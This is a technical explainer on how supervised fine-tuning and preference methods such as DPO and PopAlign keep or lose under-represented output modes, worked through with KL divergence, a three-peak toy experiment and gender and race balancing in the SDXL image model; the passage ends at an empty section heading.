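# Population-level preference alignment and supervised fine-tuning on skewed data: when under-represented outputs are lost and when they are kept

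## How fine-tuning changes the range of a model's outputs

A generative model produces text, images or other material in response to a prompt, and it can give many different outputs to the same prompt. Developers usually train the model first on a very large collection of data, then adjust its behaviour in shorter rounds of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can improve the outputs, but it can also make some kinds of output disappear.

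If an image model is asked for "a doctor" and produces a picture of a man, the picture isn't wrong, and it doesn't show whether the model is biased. Bias becomes visible across many pictures. In *PopAlign*, Li, Singh and Grover (2024) counted six women in a hundred such pictures from the image model SDXL. The bias is in the model's distribution, which is the probability it gives to each possible output for a prompt. A mode is a distinct cluster of those outputs, such as pictures of women doctors, and its share is the total probability of the outputs in it.

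### Three distributions

Fine-tuning involves three distributions, and a lot of confusion about bias comes from failing to distinguish them. The reference model is the model before fine-tuning, and women might make up 6 per cent of the doctors it generates. The fine-tuning sample is the finite set of examples that developers train on, and its shares depend on who compiled it. A folder of hospital stock photographs might be 35 per cent women. The target distribution has the shares that someone wants the model to have, such as an even split for fairness or the real proportion among practising doctors. A model that matches its sample perfectly can still be far from the target.

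Choosing a target distribution for a model's outputs also means choosing which population that distribution should represent. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size and a question with two options. Option A is preferred by 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. A model that reverses these percentages still chooses A half the time overall, so it matches the combined population exactly but gets both groups wrong.

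### Supervised fine-tuning copies its sample

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example outputs. For a prompt $x$ and an example output $y$, the model gives $y$ some probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Training changes $\theta$ so as to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right],$$

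which is the average, over the sample $\mathcal{D}$, of the negative log-probability of each example. Examples that the model already makes likely add little to the loss, and unlikely ones add a lot.

Write $p(y|x)$ for the proportions in the sample. For one prompt, adding and subtracting the same term splits the loss in two:

$$-\sum_y p \log \pi_\theta = \sum_y p \log\frac{p}{\pi_\theta} \; + \; \Big(-\sum_y p\log p\Big).$$

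The bracket on the right is the entropy of the sample, a measure of its variety, which training cannot change. The other sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the sample to the model, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Lowering the SFT loss is therefore the same as lowering this divergence (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026, *Retaining by Doing*).

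With 80 men and 20 women in the sample, for example, a model that generates women 10 per cent of the time has a loss of 0.545 (in natural logarithms). The loss reaches its minimum of 0.500, the entropy, when the model generates women 20 per cent of the time. The difference of about 0.044 is the divergence. The best possible model under this loss therefore reproduces the sample's shares, whether or not those shares are desirable.

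### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. The version above is forward KL, which averages over the data or the target. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,p)$, averages over the model's own outputs. With only two outcomes, a target share $s$ for women and a model share $m$, the two directions are

$$\text{forward: } s\log\frac{s}{m} + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-m}, \qquad \text{reverse: } m\log\frac{m}{s} + (1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{1-s}.$$

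Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove that the same formulas hold for whole modes that do not overlap, with extra terms for any mismatch inside each mode. For a target share of 20 per cent they give these values:

| Model's share of women | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.037 |
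| 1% | 0.429 | 0.181 |
| 0.01% | 1.342 | 0.222 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.223 |

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the model matches the target distribution, so a model that could match any target and was fully trained would learn the same distribution with either one. The results can differ when the model can't match the target or training stops early. Forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability of producing minority outputs approaches zero, whereas reverse KL levels off. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

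*TMPO* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it describes reverse KL as allowing collapse to a single mode "without penalty". The missing mode's own term is zero, but the remaining mode now has more probability than it does in the target distribution. This gives a total penalty of $\log\frac{1}{1-s}$, where $s$ is the missing mode's share of the target. The penalty is 0.223 for a 20 per cent minority and 0.01 for a 1 per cent minority, so dropping a smaller mode is penalised less.

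### Learning from preferences

Other methods learn from comparisons. In the usual procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, the model produces two answers to one prompt and a person marks the better one. To get from such marks to something a model can maximise, researchers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden score, the reward $r$, and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

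$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two answers and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a gap of 0.85 means about 70 per cent. Because each answer has just one reward, the formula makes no distinction between a crowd in which 70 per cent of people always prefer the first answer and a crowd in which everybody wavers and picks it 70 per cent of the time.

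Training then seeks high reward without letting the model stray too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The number $\beta$ is the divergence penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: the reward estimate is reliable only near the outputs it came from, and without the penalty a model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

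This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives line by line. Both terms are averages over the model's own outputs, so they merge into one average, of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising the average of $\log\pi - \log\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\right)$. The product in the last bracket does not sum to one over all outputs, but dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, makes it a proper distribution and only adds a constant to the problem. What remains is a KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, and it is smallest when the two are equal:

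$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{Z(x)}.$$

In words, the solution is the reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, normalised. For any two outputs $a$ and $b$ the constant $Z$ drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

This ratio implies that an output to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward. As GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, two outputs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model at every value of $\beta$. A model that rarely draws women doctors will therefore still rarely draw them if raters like pictures of women and men doctors equally. When rewards differ, a small $\beta$ magnifies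 the difference exponentially.

The derivation ends with a reverse KL divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that the direction of the KL alone does not show that preference training seeks a single mode while SFT covers them all. The reward, the reference model and $\beta$ together determine the shape of $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ already puts nearly all its probability on one mode, a model that matches it perfectly has collapsed, and by their analysis replacing the reverse penalty with a forward one does not reliably prevent this.

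Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model, and without drawing new outputs during training. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, so $Z$ cancels. Write $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the reward that the model's current probabilities imply. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

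$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other answer, with the largest updates for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

### Why proportions need judgements on sets

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) distinguishes pointwise conditions from distributional ones. A reader can check a pointwise condition, such as "every text is about sport", one text at a time. A condition such as "half of the texts mention a female character" is distributional because it describes a proportion of the whole set, so no single text can meet or break it.

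Rewards on single outputs cannot express a preference for a mix of outputs, such as half of the doctors being women. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) write expected reward as a sum of probabilities times rewards in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. If women make up a share $m$ of the doctors, that sum is $m\,r_{\text{woman}} + (1-m)\,r_{\text{man}}$, which is linear in $m$. Every split therefore scores the same if the two rewards are equal, and otherwise the best split is all women or all men.

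Equal rewards don't guarantee that two outcomes keep their relative probabilities. Sinha and colleagues show that, when training is gradient ascent on expected reward alone, the logarithm of the ratio of outcome $i$'s probability to outcome $j$'s changes at the rate $p_i a_i - p_j a_j$, where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. If two equally good outcomes have unequal probabilities, the ratio therefore shifts further toward the more probable one for as long as some worse outcome keeps the average below their reward.

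The divergence penalty complicates the argument because it makes the objective nonlinear in the output shares. If the reference share of women is 6 per cent, adding a bonus of $\beta\log(94/6)$, or about $2.75\beta$, to every picture of a woman gives an exact solution in which half the pictures show women. But no rater looking at one picture would arrive at that bonus, because calculating it requires knowing the reference model's shares and the target.

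Raters can supply the missing information if they see several outputs at once. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, use the example of the prompt "a software engineer". A rater has no reason to prefer a single picture of a woman to one of a man, or the reverse, but may well prefer a mixed set of pictures to a set showing only men. This is a population-level preference. Li and colleagues replace single outputs with sets in the Bradley–Terry model and the DPO loss. The model draws the pictures in a set independently, so the set's probability is the product of the pictures' probabilities.

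Suppose the winning set has pictures of five women and five men, and the losing set has pictures of one woman and nine men. Training then pushes the probability of pictures of women up five times and down once, and that of pictures of men up five times and down nine times, so the share of women rises. If every losing set leans male, the set version of the DPO loss keeps falling even after the model passes an even split. To prevent this, developers have to include some losing sets that lean female or stop training in time.

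### Three ways to lose a mode

Fine-tuning can make a model lose one of its output modes in three situations. The eight cases that follow test each situation separately because a remedy for one may not work for another.

The mode may be absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, a restaurant trains a recipe assistant on its own cards, all of them savoury, and the assistant stops suggesting desserts for "something for Sunday", as it used to. With a data share of zero, the forward KL over the two modes reduces to $\log\frac{1}{1-m}$, where $m$ is now the model's share of desserts. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan note that this keeps falling until $m$ reaches zero. The infinite penalty shown in the table for dropping a mode under forward KL applies only to modes that the data contain.

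A mode can also be present in the data but rare. Suppose 1 per cent of weddings take place in the snow and someone fine-tunes an image model on wedding photographs. If 1 per cent of the photographs in the sample also show snow, the SFT loss is lowest when the model generates snow 1 per cent of the time. That rate matches the data, but it is too low if the target is higher. A small sample may also miss the rare mode entirely. Among 100 photographs of randomly chosen weddings, the chance that none shows snow is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. With 1,000 photographs, the chance is below one in twenty thousand.

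A mode can also be common in the data but preferred by fewer people. Suppose ten colleagues each compare a formal and a jokey draft of a party invitation, and seven prefer the formal one. Each comparison contains one draft of each style, so half of the drafts in the data are jokey. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the seven-to-three split corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(7/3)$. If the reference model produces both styles equally often, the exact solution at $\beta = 1$ produces 70 per cent formal and 30 per cent jokey invitations. Any smaller $\beta$ reduces the jokey share below the 30 per cent of colleagues who preferred that style.

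## Three peaks on a line: the experiment in which supervised fine-tuning loses one

Li and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with their own method on a model that generates a single number before turning to images. The model's outputs fall into three bell-shaped (Gaussian) peaks around −7, 0 and 7, each with a standard deviation of 1. At the start, the left peak has 66.5 per cent of the probability, the middle peak 24.5 per cent and the right peak 9.0 per cent.

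The outer peaks stand for two groups, such as men and women, with the right-hand group under-represented. The middle peak stands for something unrelated, such as trees or buildings. Ideally, fine-tuning would even out the outer peaks and leave the middle one unchanged.

The fine-tuning data contain 1,000 samples, none from the middle peak, much as the preference data in the image experiments contain only prompts with people. Li and colleagues trained one copy of the model to convergence with SFT and another with PopAlign, their preference method for sets of outputs, at a divergence penalty β of 0.5. Training could change each peak's centre, width and share, which gives the model eight adjustable numbers (only two of the three shares are free, because they must sum to one).

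Both methods evened out the outer peaks. PopAlign kept the middle peak and SFT lost it.

The experiment tests only the first of the three situations, the absent mode. The peak that SFT removed had held almost a quarter of the model's output but was absent from the data. The minority here is the right peak, which grew from 9 per cent to about half under SFT, so the result is not evidence that SFT fails minorities. The experiment also doesn't show what SFT does to a mode that is rare in the data, and it has no raters who disagree.

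### How supervised fine-tuning removes the middle peak

Li and colleagues plot the outcome but don't report the final shares. Their starting values are enough to calculate what each loss should do. Unless the text says otherwise, the figures in the rest of this account of the experiment come from such calculations, not from their measurements. The calculations assume that training changes only the peaks' shares, not their positions or widths.

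The peaks barely overlap. A sample from the left peak has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of landing closer to the middle peak's centre than to its own, so each output effectively belongs to one peak.

The starting shares come from a formula called the softmax. Each peak $k$ has an unrestricted number $z_k$, its logit, and the softmax turns the logits into shares $q_k$:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

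The logits start at 1, 0 and −1. Suppose that training adjusts these logits by plain gradient descent, which means moving each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a training example from peak $j$, the SFT loss is $-\log q_j$, apart from terms for the example's position inside the peak. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial \log q_j}{\partial z_k} = \mathbb{1}[j=k] - q_k,$$

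where the bracket is 1 if $j$ and $k$ are the same peak and 0 otherwise. So an example raises its own peak's logit by an amount proportional to $1-q_j$ and lowers every other logit $k$ in proportion to $q_k$. If a share $p_k$ of the data comes from peak $k$, averaging over the data gives

$$\text{SFT push on } z_k = p_k - q_k.$$

The push on a peak is its share of the data minus its share in the model. The middle peak's share of the data is zero, so its push is $-q_{\text{middle}}$, which stays negative until the peak is gone from the model.

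With an even split in the data, the first step's pushes are −0.165 on the left peak, −0.245 on the middle peak and +0.410 on the right peak. The middle peak gets a stronger downward push than the over-represented left peak, although the data give no reason to lower it.

The loss is lowest when the three peaks have shares of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Keeping the middle peak at its original 24.5 per cent would raise the loss by $\log\frac{1}{1-0.245}$, or 0.281, which is the forward KL penalty for a mode with no data.

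But the decline is slow. Once the outer peaks are level, the middle share $m$ falls at a rate of $\frac{3}{2}m^2(1-m)$, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Falling from 20 per cent to 1 per cent takes about 65 units of time, and falling to 0.1 per cent takes about 670. A developer who stops early would still see some output from the middle peak. Li and colleagues trained to convergence, which gives the peak the most time to disappear.

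### Why a pairwise loss doesn't push it down

DPO compares a winning output $y_w$ with a losing output $y_l$. In the gradient of its loss, the change in $\log q$ for the loser is subtracted from the change for the winner. Both contain the same term $-q_k$, so it cancels:

$$\big(\mathbb{1}[y_w\in k]-q_k\big)-\big(\mathbb{1}[y_l\in k]-q_k\big)=\mathbb{1}[y_w\in k]-\mathbb{1}[y_l\in k].$$

The push on a logit is therefore

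$$\text{pairwise push on } z_k=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\omega\,\big(\mathbb{1}[y_w\in k]-\mathbb{1}[y_l\in k]\big)\big].$$

The weight $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1. It starts at one half and shrinks for pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Apart from this weight, the push on a peak is its share of the winners minus its share of the losers, so a peak that appears among neither gets no push. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for single outputs, where each pair pushes the winner's logit up and the loser's logit down by the same amount.

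The cancellation also works for sets if the winning and losing sets are the same size, as they are in PopAlign. A winning set of ten outputs contributes ten copies of $-q_k$, and a losing set of ten removes ten.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the winners split evenly between the outer peaks and that the losers come from the reference model's outer peaks, in their original proportions. The losers are then 88.1 per cent left and 11.9 per cent right. The first pushes are:

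| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| SFT push | −0.165 | −0.245 | +0.410 |
| Pairwise push, β = 1 | −0.190 | 0 | +0.190 |

To find where the pairwise loss ends up, one can use a formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. For winners and losers drawn independently, they show that the DPO loss is lowest when

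$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\text{share of } y \text{ among winners}}{\text{share of } y \text{ among losers}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The reference model weights the left peak more heavily than the right by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The winners are balanced between these two outer peaks, while the losers have the same 7.4-to-1 imbalance as the reference model, so at β = 1 the correction exactly cancels the original bias and the two peaks end up equal.

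The formula doesn't give a value for the middle peak, because that peak's share is zero among both winners and losers. Gradient descent does give one. Its updates to the two outer logits are equal and opposite, so the sum of those logits never changes. They start at 1 and −1 and end equal, so both must end at 0. The middle logit stays at 0 throughout, so the model ends with one third of its output in each peak.

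### The middle peak's share still moves

The middle peak's share grows from 24.5 to 33.3 per cent, even though its logit stays constant, because the softmax divides by a total that shrinks. The outer peaks contribute $e^1 + e^{-1} = 3.09$ to that total at the start and 2 at the end.

This appears to contradict a theorem by Pan and colleagues that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of an absent output unchanged. Their proof lets each output's log-probability, relative to the reference model, change independently, without requiring the probabilities to sum to one. In this example, the result holds for the logit but not for the share.

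Ma and colleagues include the normalisation. If $u_k$ is the push on logit $k$ and $\gamma$ the step size, their result for the change in a share is

$$\Delta q_k=\gamma\,q_k\Big(u_k-\sum_j u_j q_j\Big).$$

For the middle peak $u_k$ is zero, so the sum alone determines how its share changes. At the start, training pushes down a peak with 66.5 per cent of the output and pushes up one with 9 per cent. The sum is −0.110, so the middle share rises. More generally, a mode absent from the data gains share while training moves probability from common outputs to rare ones, and loses share when training does the reverse. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the same effect for pairs, where outputs outside the data gain probability when the combined probability of the winner and loser falls.

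All of this assumes that the middle peak is missing from both winners and losers. If the winners are still split evenly between the outer peaks but the losers are ordinary samples from the whole reference model, 24.5 per cent of the losers come from the middle peak. The middle peak then loses comparisons and never wins one. At β = 1, the optimum gives the three peaks weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the same as SFT. Building a preference dataset by pairing curated winners with unfiltered model output could therefore accidentally remove a mode.

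### A shift common to winners and losers leaves the loss unchanged

One third in each peak is where gradient descent happens to arrive. The loss is at its minimum there, but many other sets of shares give exactly the same minimum. To see why, add the same number $c$ to the log-probability of the winner and of the loser. The quantity inside the DPO loss becomes

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}+c\right]-\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}+c\right],$$

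and the two $c$ terms cancel. Adding $c$ to a log-probability means multiplying the probability by $e^c$. Both outer peaks can therefore shrink or grow by the same factor, with the middle peak taking up the difference, and the loss stays the same. The argument doesn't depend on β or on the number of pairs, as long as every winner and loser shifts by the same amount.

Some possible outcomes show how much freedom this leaves:

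| Outcome | Left | Middle | Right | SFT loss | Pairwise loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.408 | 0.693 |
| End of SFT | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.529 |
| Gradient descent on the pairwise loss | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.099 | 0.529 |
| Middle share held fixed | 0.378 | 0.245 | 0.378 | 0.974 | 0.529 |
| Middle peak takes over | 0.050 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 2.996 | 0.529 |

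The SFT loss is different for each of these outcomes and is lowest for the one without a middle peak. The pairwise loss is the same for every outcome in which the outer peaks are equal. A developer who wants to even out the outer peaks and change nothing else would aim for 0.378, 0.245 and 0.378, but the pairwise loss is no lower for that result than for a model that produces trees 90 per cent of the time.

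Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this property likelihood underdetermination. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes it geometrically for a single pair. The loss gives one equation for two probabilities, so the solutions form a line, which extends to the point where both probabilities are close to zero.

So PopAlign's success with the middle peak depends partly on the path that training takes, as well as on the loss. Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with three possible outputs. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first output beats the second. If the trained model gives the first two outputs probabilities $a$ and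 $b$, the loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. This reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero, so a model can minimise the loss while producing the third output 90 per cent of the time.

Ma and colleagues reply that training cannot get there, because in their formula an output's probability changes in proportion to its current value, so an output with probability zero stays at zero. Both sides are right, since Xu and colleagues describe which models minimise the loss, and Ma and colleagues describe which of those models gradient descent can reach from a given start.

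The reply doesn't apply to modes whose starting share is above zero, such as the middle peak. Xu and colleagues also trained small neural networks on eight prompts with eight responses each, using data that covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. One uncovered response rose from 0.11 to 0.23 under DPO. Normalisation alone can cause such a rise, as the middle peak shows. In a network, shared parameters could also cause it, because an update meant for one response can directly change the logit of another. Ma and colleagues assume that such side effects are close to zero. In their own test, with twenty prompts and twenty responses, they hid some combinations from training and saw no obvious excess probability on them. They suspect that the problem is limited to extreme synthetic cases.

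The simplest way to make the loss determine the middle share is to put the middle peak into the data. If 24.5 per cent of the winners and 24.5 per cent of the losers come from it, and the outer peaks split the rest as before, the unique optimum at β = 1 has shares of 0.378, 0.245 and 0.378. SFT on those winners gives the same shares, so the two methods no longer differ. Mixing examples of older behaviour into new training data in this way is called replay.

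Guo and colleagues change the loss instead. They split the DPO loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a part that keeps the model close to the reference model. The second part needs no labels, so it can cover all possible outputs, not only those in the data. If it does, and an optimum exists, the model at that optimum multiplies the reference probability of every unobserved output by the same fixed factor. That factor need not be 1, so a peak missing from the data can still grow or shrink, but its share of the probability is no longer arbitrary.

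### A puzzle about β

The calculation at β = 1 fits the result Li and colleagues report, in which the outer peaks are level and the middle peak survives. But they used β = 0.5. At that value, the exponent $1/\beta$ in the formula from Pan and colleagues is 2, so the formula applies the correction twice. The first application cancels the bias, and the second creates an equal bias in the opposite direction. Under gradient descent, the logits go from 1, 0, −1 to −1, 0, 1, making the final model a mirror image of the original.

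| β | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| 0.9 | 0.297 | 0.332 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Under these assumptions, the group that began with 9 per cent of the output would end with two thirds of it, but Li and colleagues report a balanced output.

The mismatch appears in more than one setting. The paper also reports the three-peak test at β = 0.1 and β = 0.9, and finds that a higher β generally left a larger gap between the model and the even split. In the table, a higher β brings the outer peaks closer together. The paper gives the intuitive explanation that a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to its biased starting point. This would also hold for the ideal optimum if β were above 1, where the correction is too weak.

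The composition of the winning and losing sets could explain the result at β = 0.5. Li and colleagues don't specify how they divided the 1,000 samples between the two. If the left peak made up 73 per cent of the losers rather than 88 per cent, β = 0.5 would give level outer peaks. In the image experiments, SFT trains on the winners alone. If it did so here too, the winners were probably close to even, because SFT copies its training sample and its output was balanced.

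Alternatively, the effective penalty may not have been 0.5. In deriving their loss, Li and colleagues replace β with $\beta' = 2NT\beta$, where $N$ is the number of outputs in a set and $T$ is the number of steps an image model takes to remove noise from a picture. A model that generates one number has no such steps. If $N$ and $T$ are both 1, a β of 0.5 becomes 1, and the calculation gives exact balance. But a β of 0.1 would then become 0.2 and put about 98 per cent of the output at the right peak, which still conflicts with the reported trend.

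Training may also have stopped before reaching the optimum. The path from the original shares to their mirror image passes through an even split, so a model that stopped halfway would look balanced. However, Li and colleagues say they trained until convergence, and at the even split the pairwise push would still be about two fifths as strong as at the start.

Or the pairwise formula may simply be the wrong one for the loss they used, which breaks the pairs up.

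### What happens when the pairs are broken up

Handling whole sets at once takes a lot of computation, so PopAlign scores outputs one at a time. Write $h$ for an output's log-probability relative to the reference model, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Training maximises $\log\sigma(\beta'(h-\mu))$ for an output from a winning set and $\log\sigma(-\beta'(h-\mu))$ for one from a losing set. The number $\mu$ is a baseline estimated from the current batch:

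$$\mu=\alpha\,(\text{average } h \text{ of winners})+(1-\alpha)\,(\text{average } h \text{ of losers}).$$

The normal setting is $\alpha = 0.5$, which puts the baseline midway between the two averages.

The baseline matters for the middle peak. Each winner still contributes a term $-q_k$ and each loser removes one, but these terms now have separate weights. They cancel only if the winners' average weight equals the losers'. If training treats $\mu$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, the push on the middle logit is

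$$-\beta'\,q_{\text{middle}}\,(\text{average weight of winners}-\text{average weight of losers}).$$

When the winners weigh more, the loss partly behaves like SFT and pushes the absent peak down. When the losers weigh more, the peak rises. Li and colleagues tried three values of $\alpha$ on the three-peak model. The weights below are calculated for the moment when the outer peaks are level, with the same winners and losers as before and an effective penalty of 0.5:

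| α | Weight of winners | Weight of losers | Push on middle logit | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.433 | 0.475 | up | training diverges |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.452 | almost none | balanced, middle peak kept |
| 0.75 | 0.478 | 0.429 | down | smaller gap between outer peaks |

The calculation agrees with Li and colleagues' explanation of the divergence. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the force pushing the model away from losing outputs is stronger than the force pulling it toward winning ones. Probability then leaves the region that the data cover, and the data don't determine where it goes. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the pull is stronger. Li and colleagues report this as better balance with a weaker effective penalty, but the same setting should also restore some of SFT's pressure on the absent peak.

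Batch centring doesn't clearly resolve the puzzle about β. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the assumed samples, the outer peaks in the calculation still move past the even split, at a little under half the initial speed. Real batches are noisy, and Li and colleagues also let the centres and widths change, so the trained model could have settled somewhere else. The published description doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

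### When the model is a neural network

Unlike a model with eight adjustable numbers, a neural network can memorise 1,000 samples, and preference training may make it lose peaks that are in the data. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, trained a small diffusion model on points in a plane that formed eight Gaussian clusters. A diffusion model generates an output by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They labelled four clusters as winners and four as losers, then fine-tuned the network with a version of DPO on randomly chosen pairs.

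The ideal result would keep all four winning clusters. The trained models departed from the ideal distribution, and those trained for too long overfitted and collapsed onto fewer modes. The data in this test included every cluster, so the cause differs from the one that removed the middle peak under SFT. To avoid overfitting, Jiang and colleagues fine-tune the network only briefly. When it generates an output, they enlarge the difference between its prediction and the reference model's, then add it to the reference model's prediction.

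## Balancing gender and race in an image model

Li and colleagues ran their main experiment on the image model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which drew only six women among a hundred doctors and none among a hundred engineers. SDXL may still draw women engineers occasionally, since a model that drew them 3 per cent of the time would produce none in a hundred images about one time in twenty. Shares this low make balanced training sets hard to find. If 6 per cent of the doctors a model draws are women, a random set of ten contains exactly five women about once in 7,000 tries.

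### Building the winning and losing sets

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the prompt. They had ChatGPT write 300 identity-neutral prompts, such as one about a botanist cataloguing plants in a forest, and added words for gender (male, female) and race (white, Asian, Black, Latino Hispanic, Indian, Middle Eastern) to make identity-specific prompts. SDXL then generated 10 pictures for each identity-specific prompt and 100 for each neutral one. The pictures from identity-specific prompts formed the winning sets, and those from neutral prompts the losing sets. In training, every picture has the neutral prompt as its caption, so a picture generated from "Asian male engineer" becomes an example of "engineer".

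Li and colleagues used a face detector and a classifier to check that the pictures matched their prompts, and dropped pairs of sets that failed. This removed many pictures of astronauts, because their helmets hid their faces.

The developers decided in advance which kind of set wins, so no rater compared the sets. Women doctors are rare in the reference model but common in the winning data, so they are not at risk of disappearing through any of the three routes described earlier. The experiment instead tests how well each method brings a rare mode back. SFT on the winning pictures should also do this, because SFT learns to match the data it is trained on.

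### From sets of pictures to single pictures

PopAlign starts from the Bradley–Terry formula and the DPO loss, with sets of $N$ pictures in place of single outputs. A set's probability is the product of its pictures' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. With $h(x)$ again standing for a picture's log-probability relative to the reference model, training should maximise

$$\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(x_i^w)-h(x_i^l)\big]\Big).$$

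SDXL makes each picture by removing noise in $T$ steps, and $h$ is a sum over those steps. The formula therefore contains $NT$ differences, too many to compute for every update. Jensen's inequality allows training to use a random sample of them instead. The function $\log\sigma$ is concave, which means that its value at an average is at least as high as the average of its values. Rewriting the sum as $NT$ times an average gives

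$$\log\sigma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{i,t}\big[NT\beta(h^w_{i,t}-h^l_{i,t})\big]\Big)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{i,t}\Big[\log\sigma\big(NT\beta(h^w_{i,t}-h^l_{i,t})\big)\Big].$$

Computing the right-hand side takes one winner, one loser and one step at a time. To remove the pairing as well, Li and colleagues add and subtract a centring number $\mu$. Let $u = NT\beta(h^w-\mu)$ and $v = NT\beta(\mu-h^l)$, so the quantity inside $\sigma$ is $u+v$.

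At this point the paper's appendix prints "≤". That would make the final formula an upper bound on the line before it, and raising an upper bound need not raise the thing beneath it. The sign is a slip. Applying Jensen's inequality to the two halves gives

$$\log\sigma(u+v)=\log\sigma\Big(\frac{2u+2v}{2}\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\log\sigma(2u)+\tfrac12\log\sigma(2v),$$

which restores the lower bound. The two terms on the right are the single-output objectives from the three-peak experiment, one for winners and one for losers, and the doubling explains the constant $\beta' = 2NT\beta$.

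The second bound is exact when the winner is as far above $\mu$ as the loser is below it, which is a good reason to put $\mu$ midway between the two averages. Otherwise the two sides differ. With $u=2$ and $v=0$, for example, the left side is −0.13 and the right side is −0.36. Raising the lower bound on the set objective is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that both objectives have the same optimum.

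The final objective uses individual images and no longer contains any sets. Training raises the probability of an image of a male doctor from a winning set and lowers that of a nearly identical image from a losing set. Only the proportions of men and women still reflect the preference for balance, because men make up about half of the doctors in the winning sets and about 94 per cent of those in the losing sets.

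### Measuring the balance

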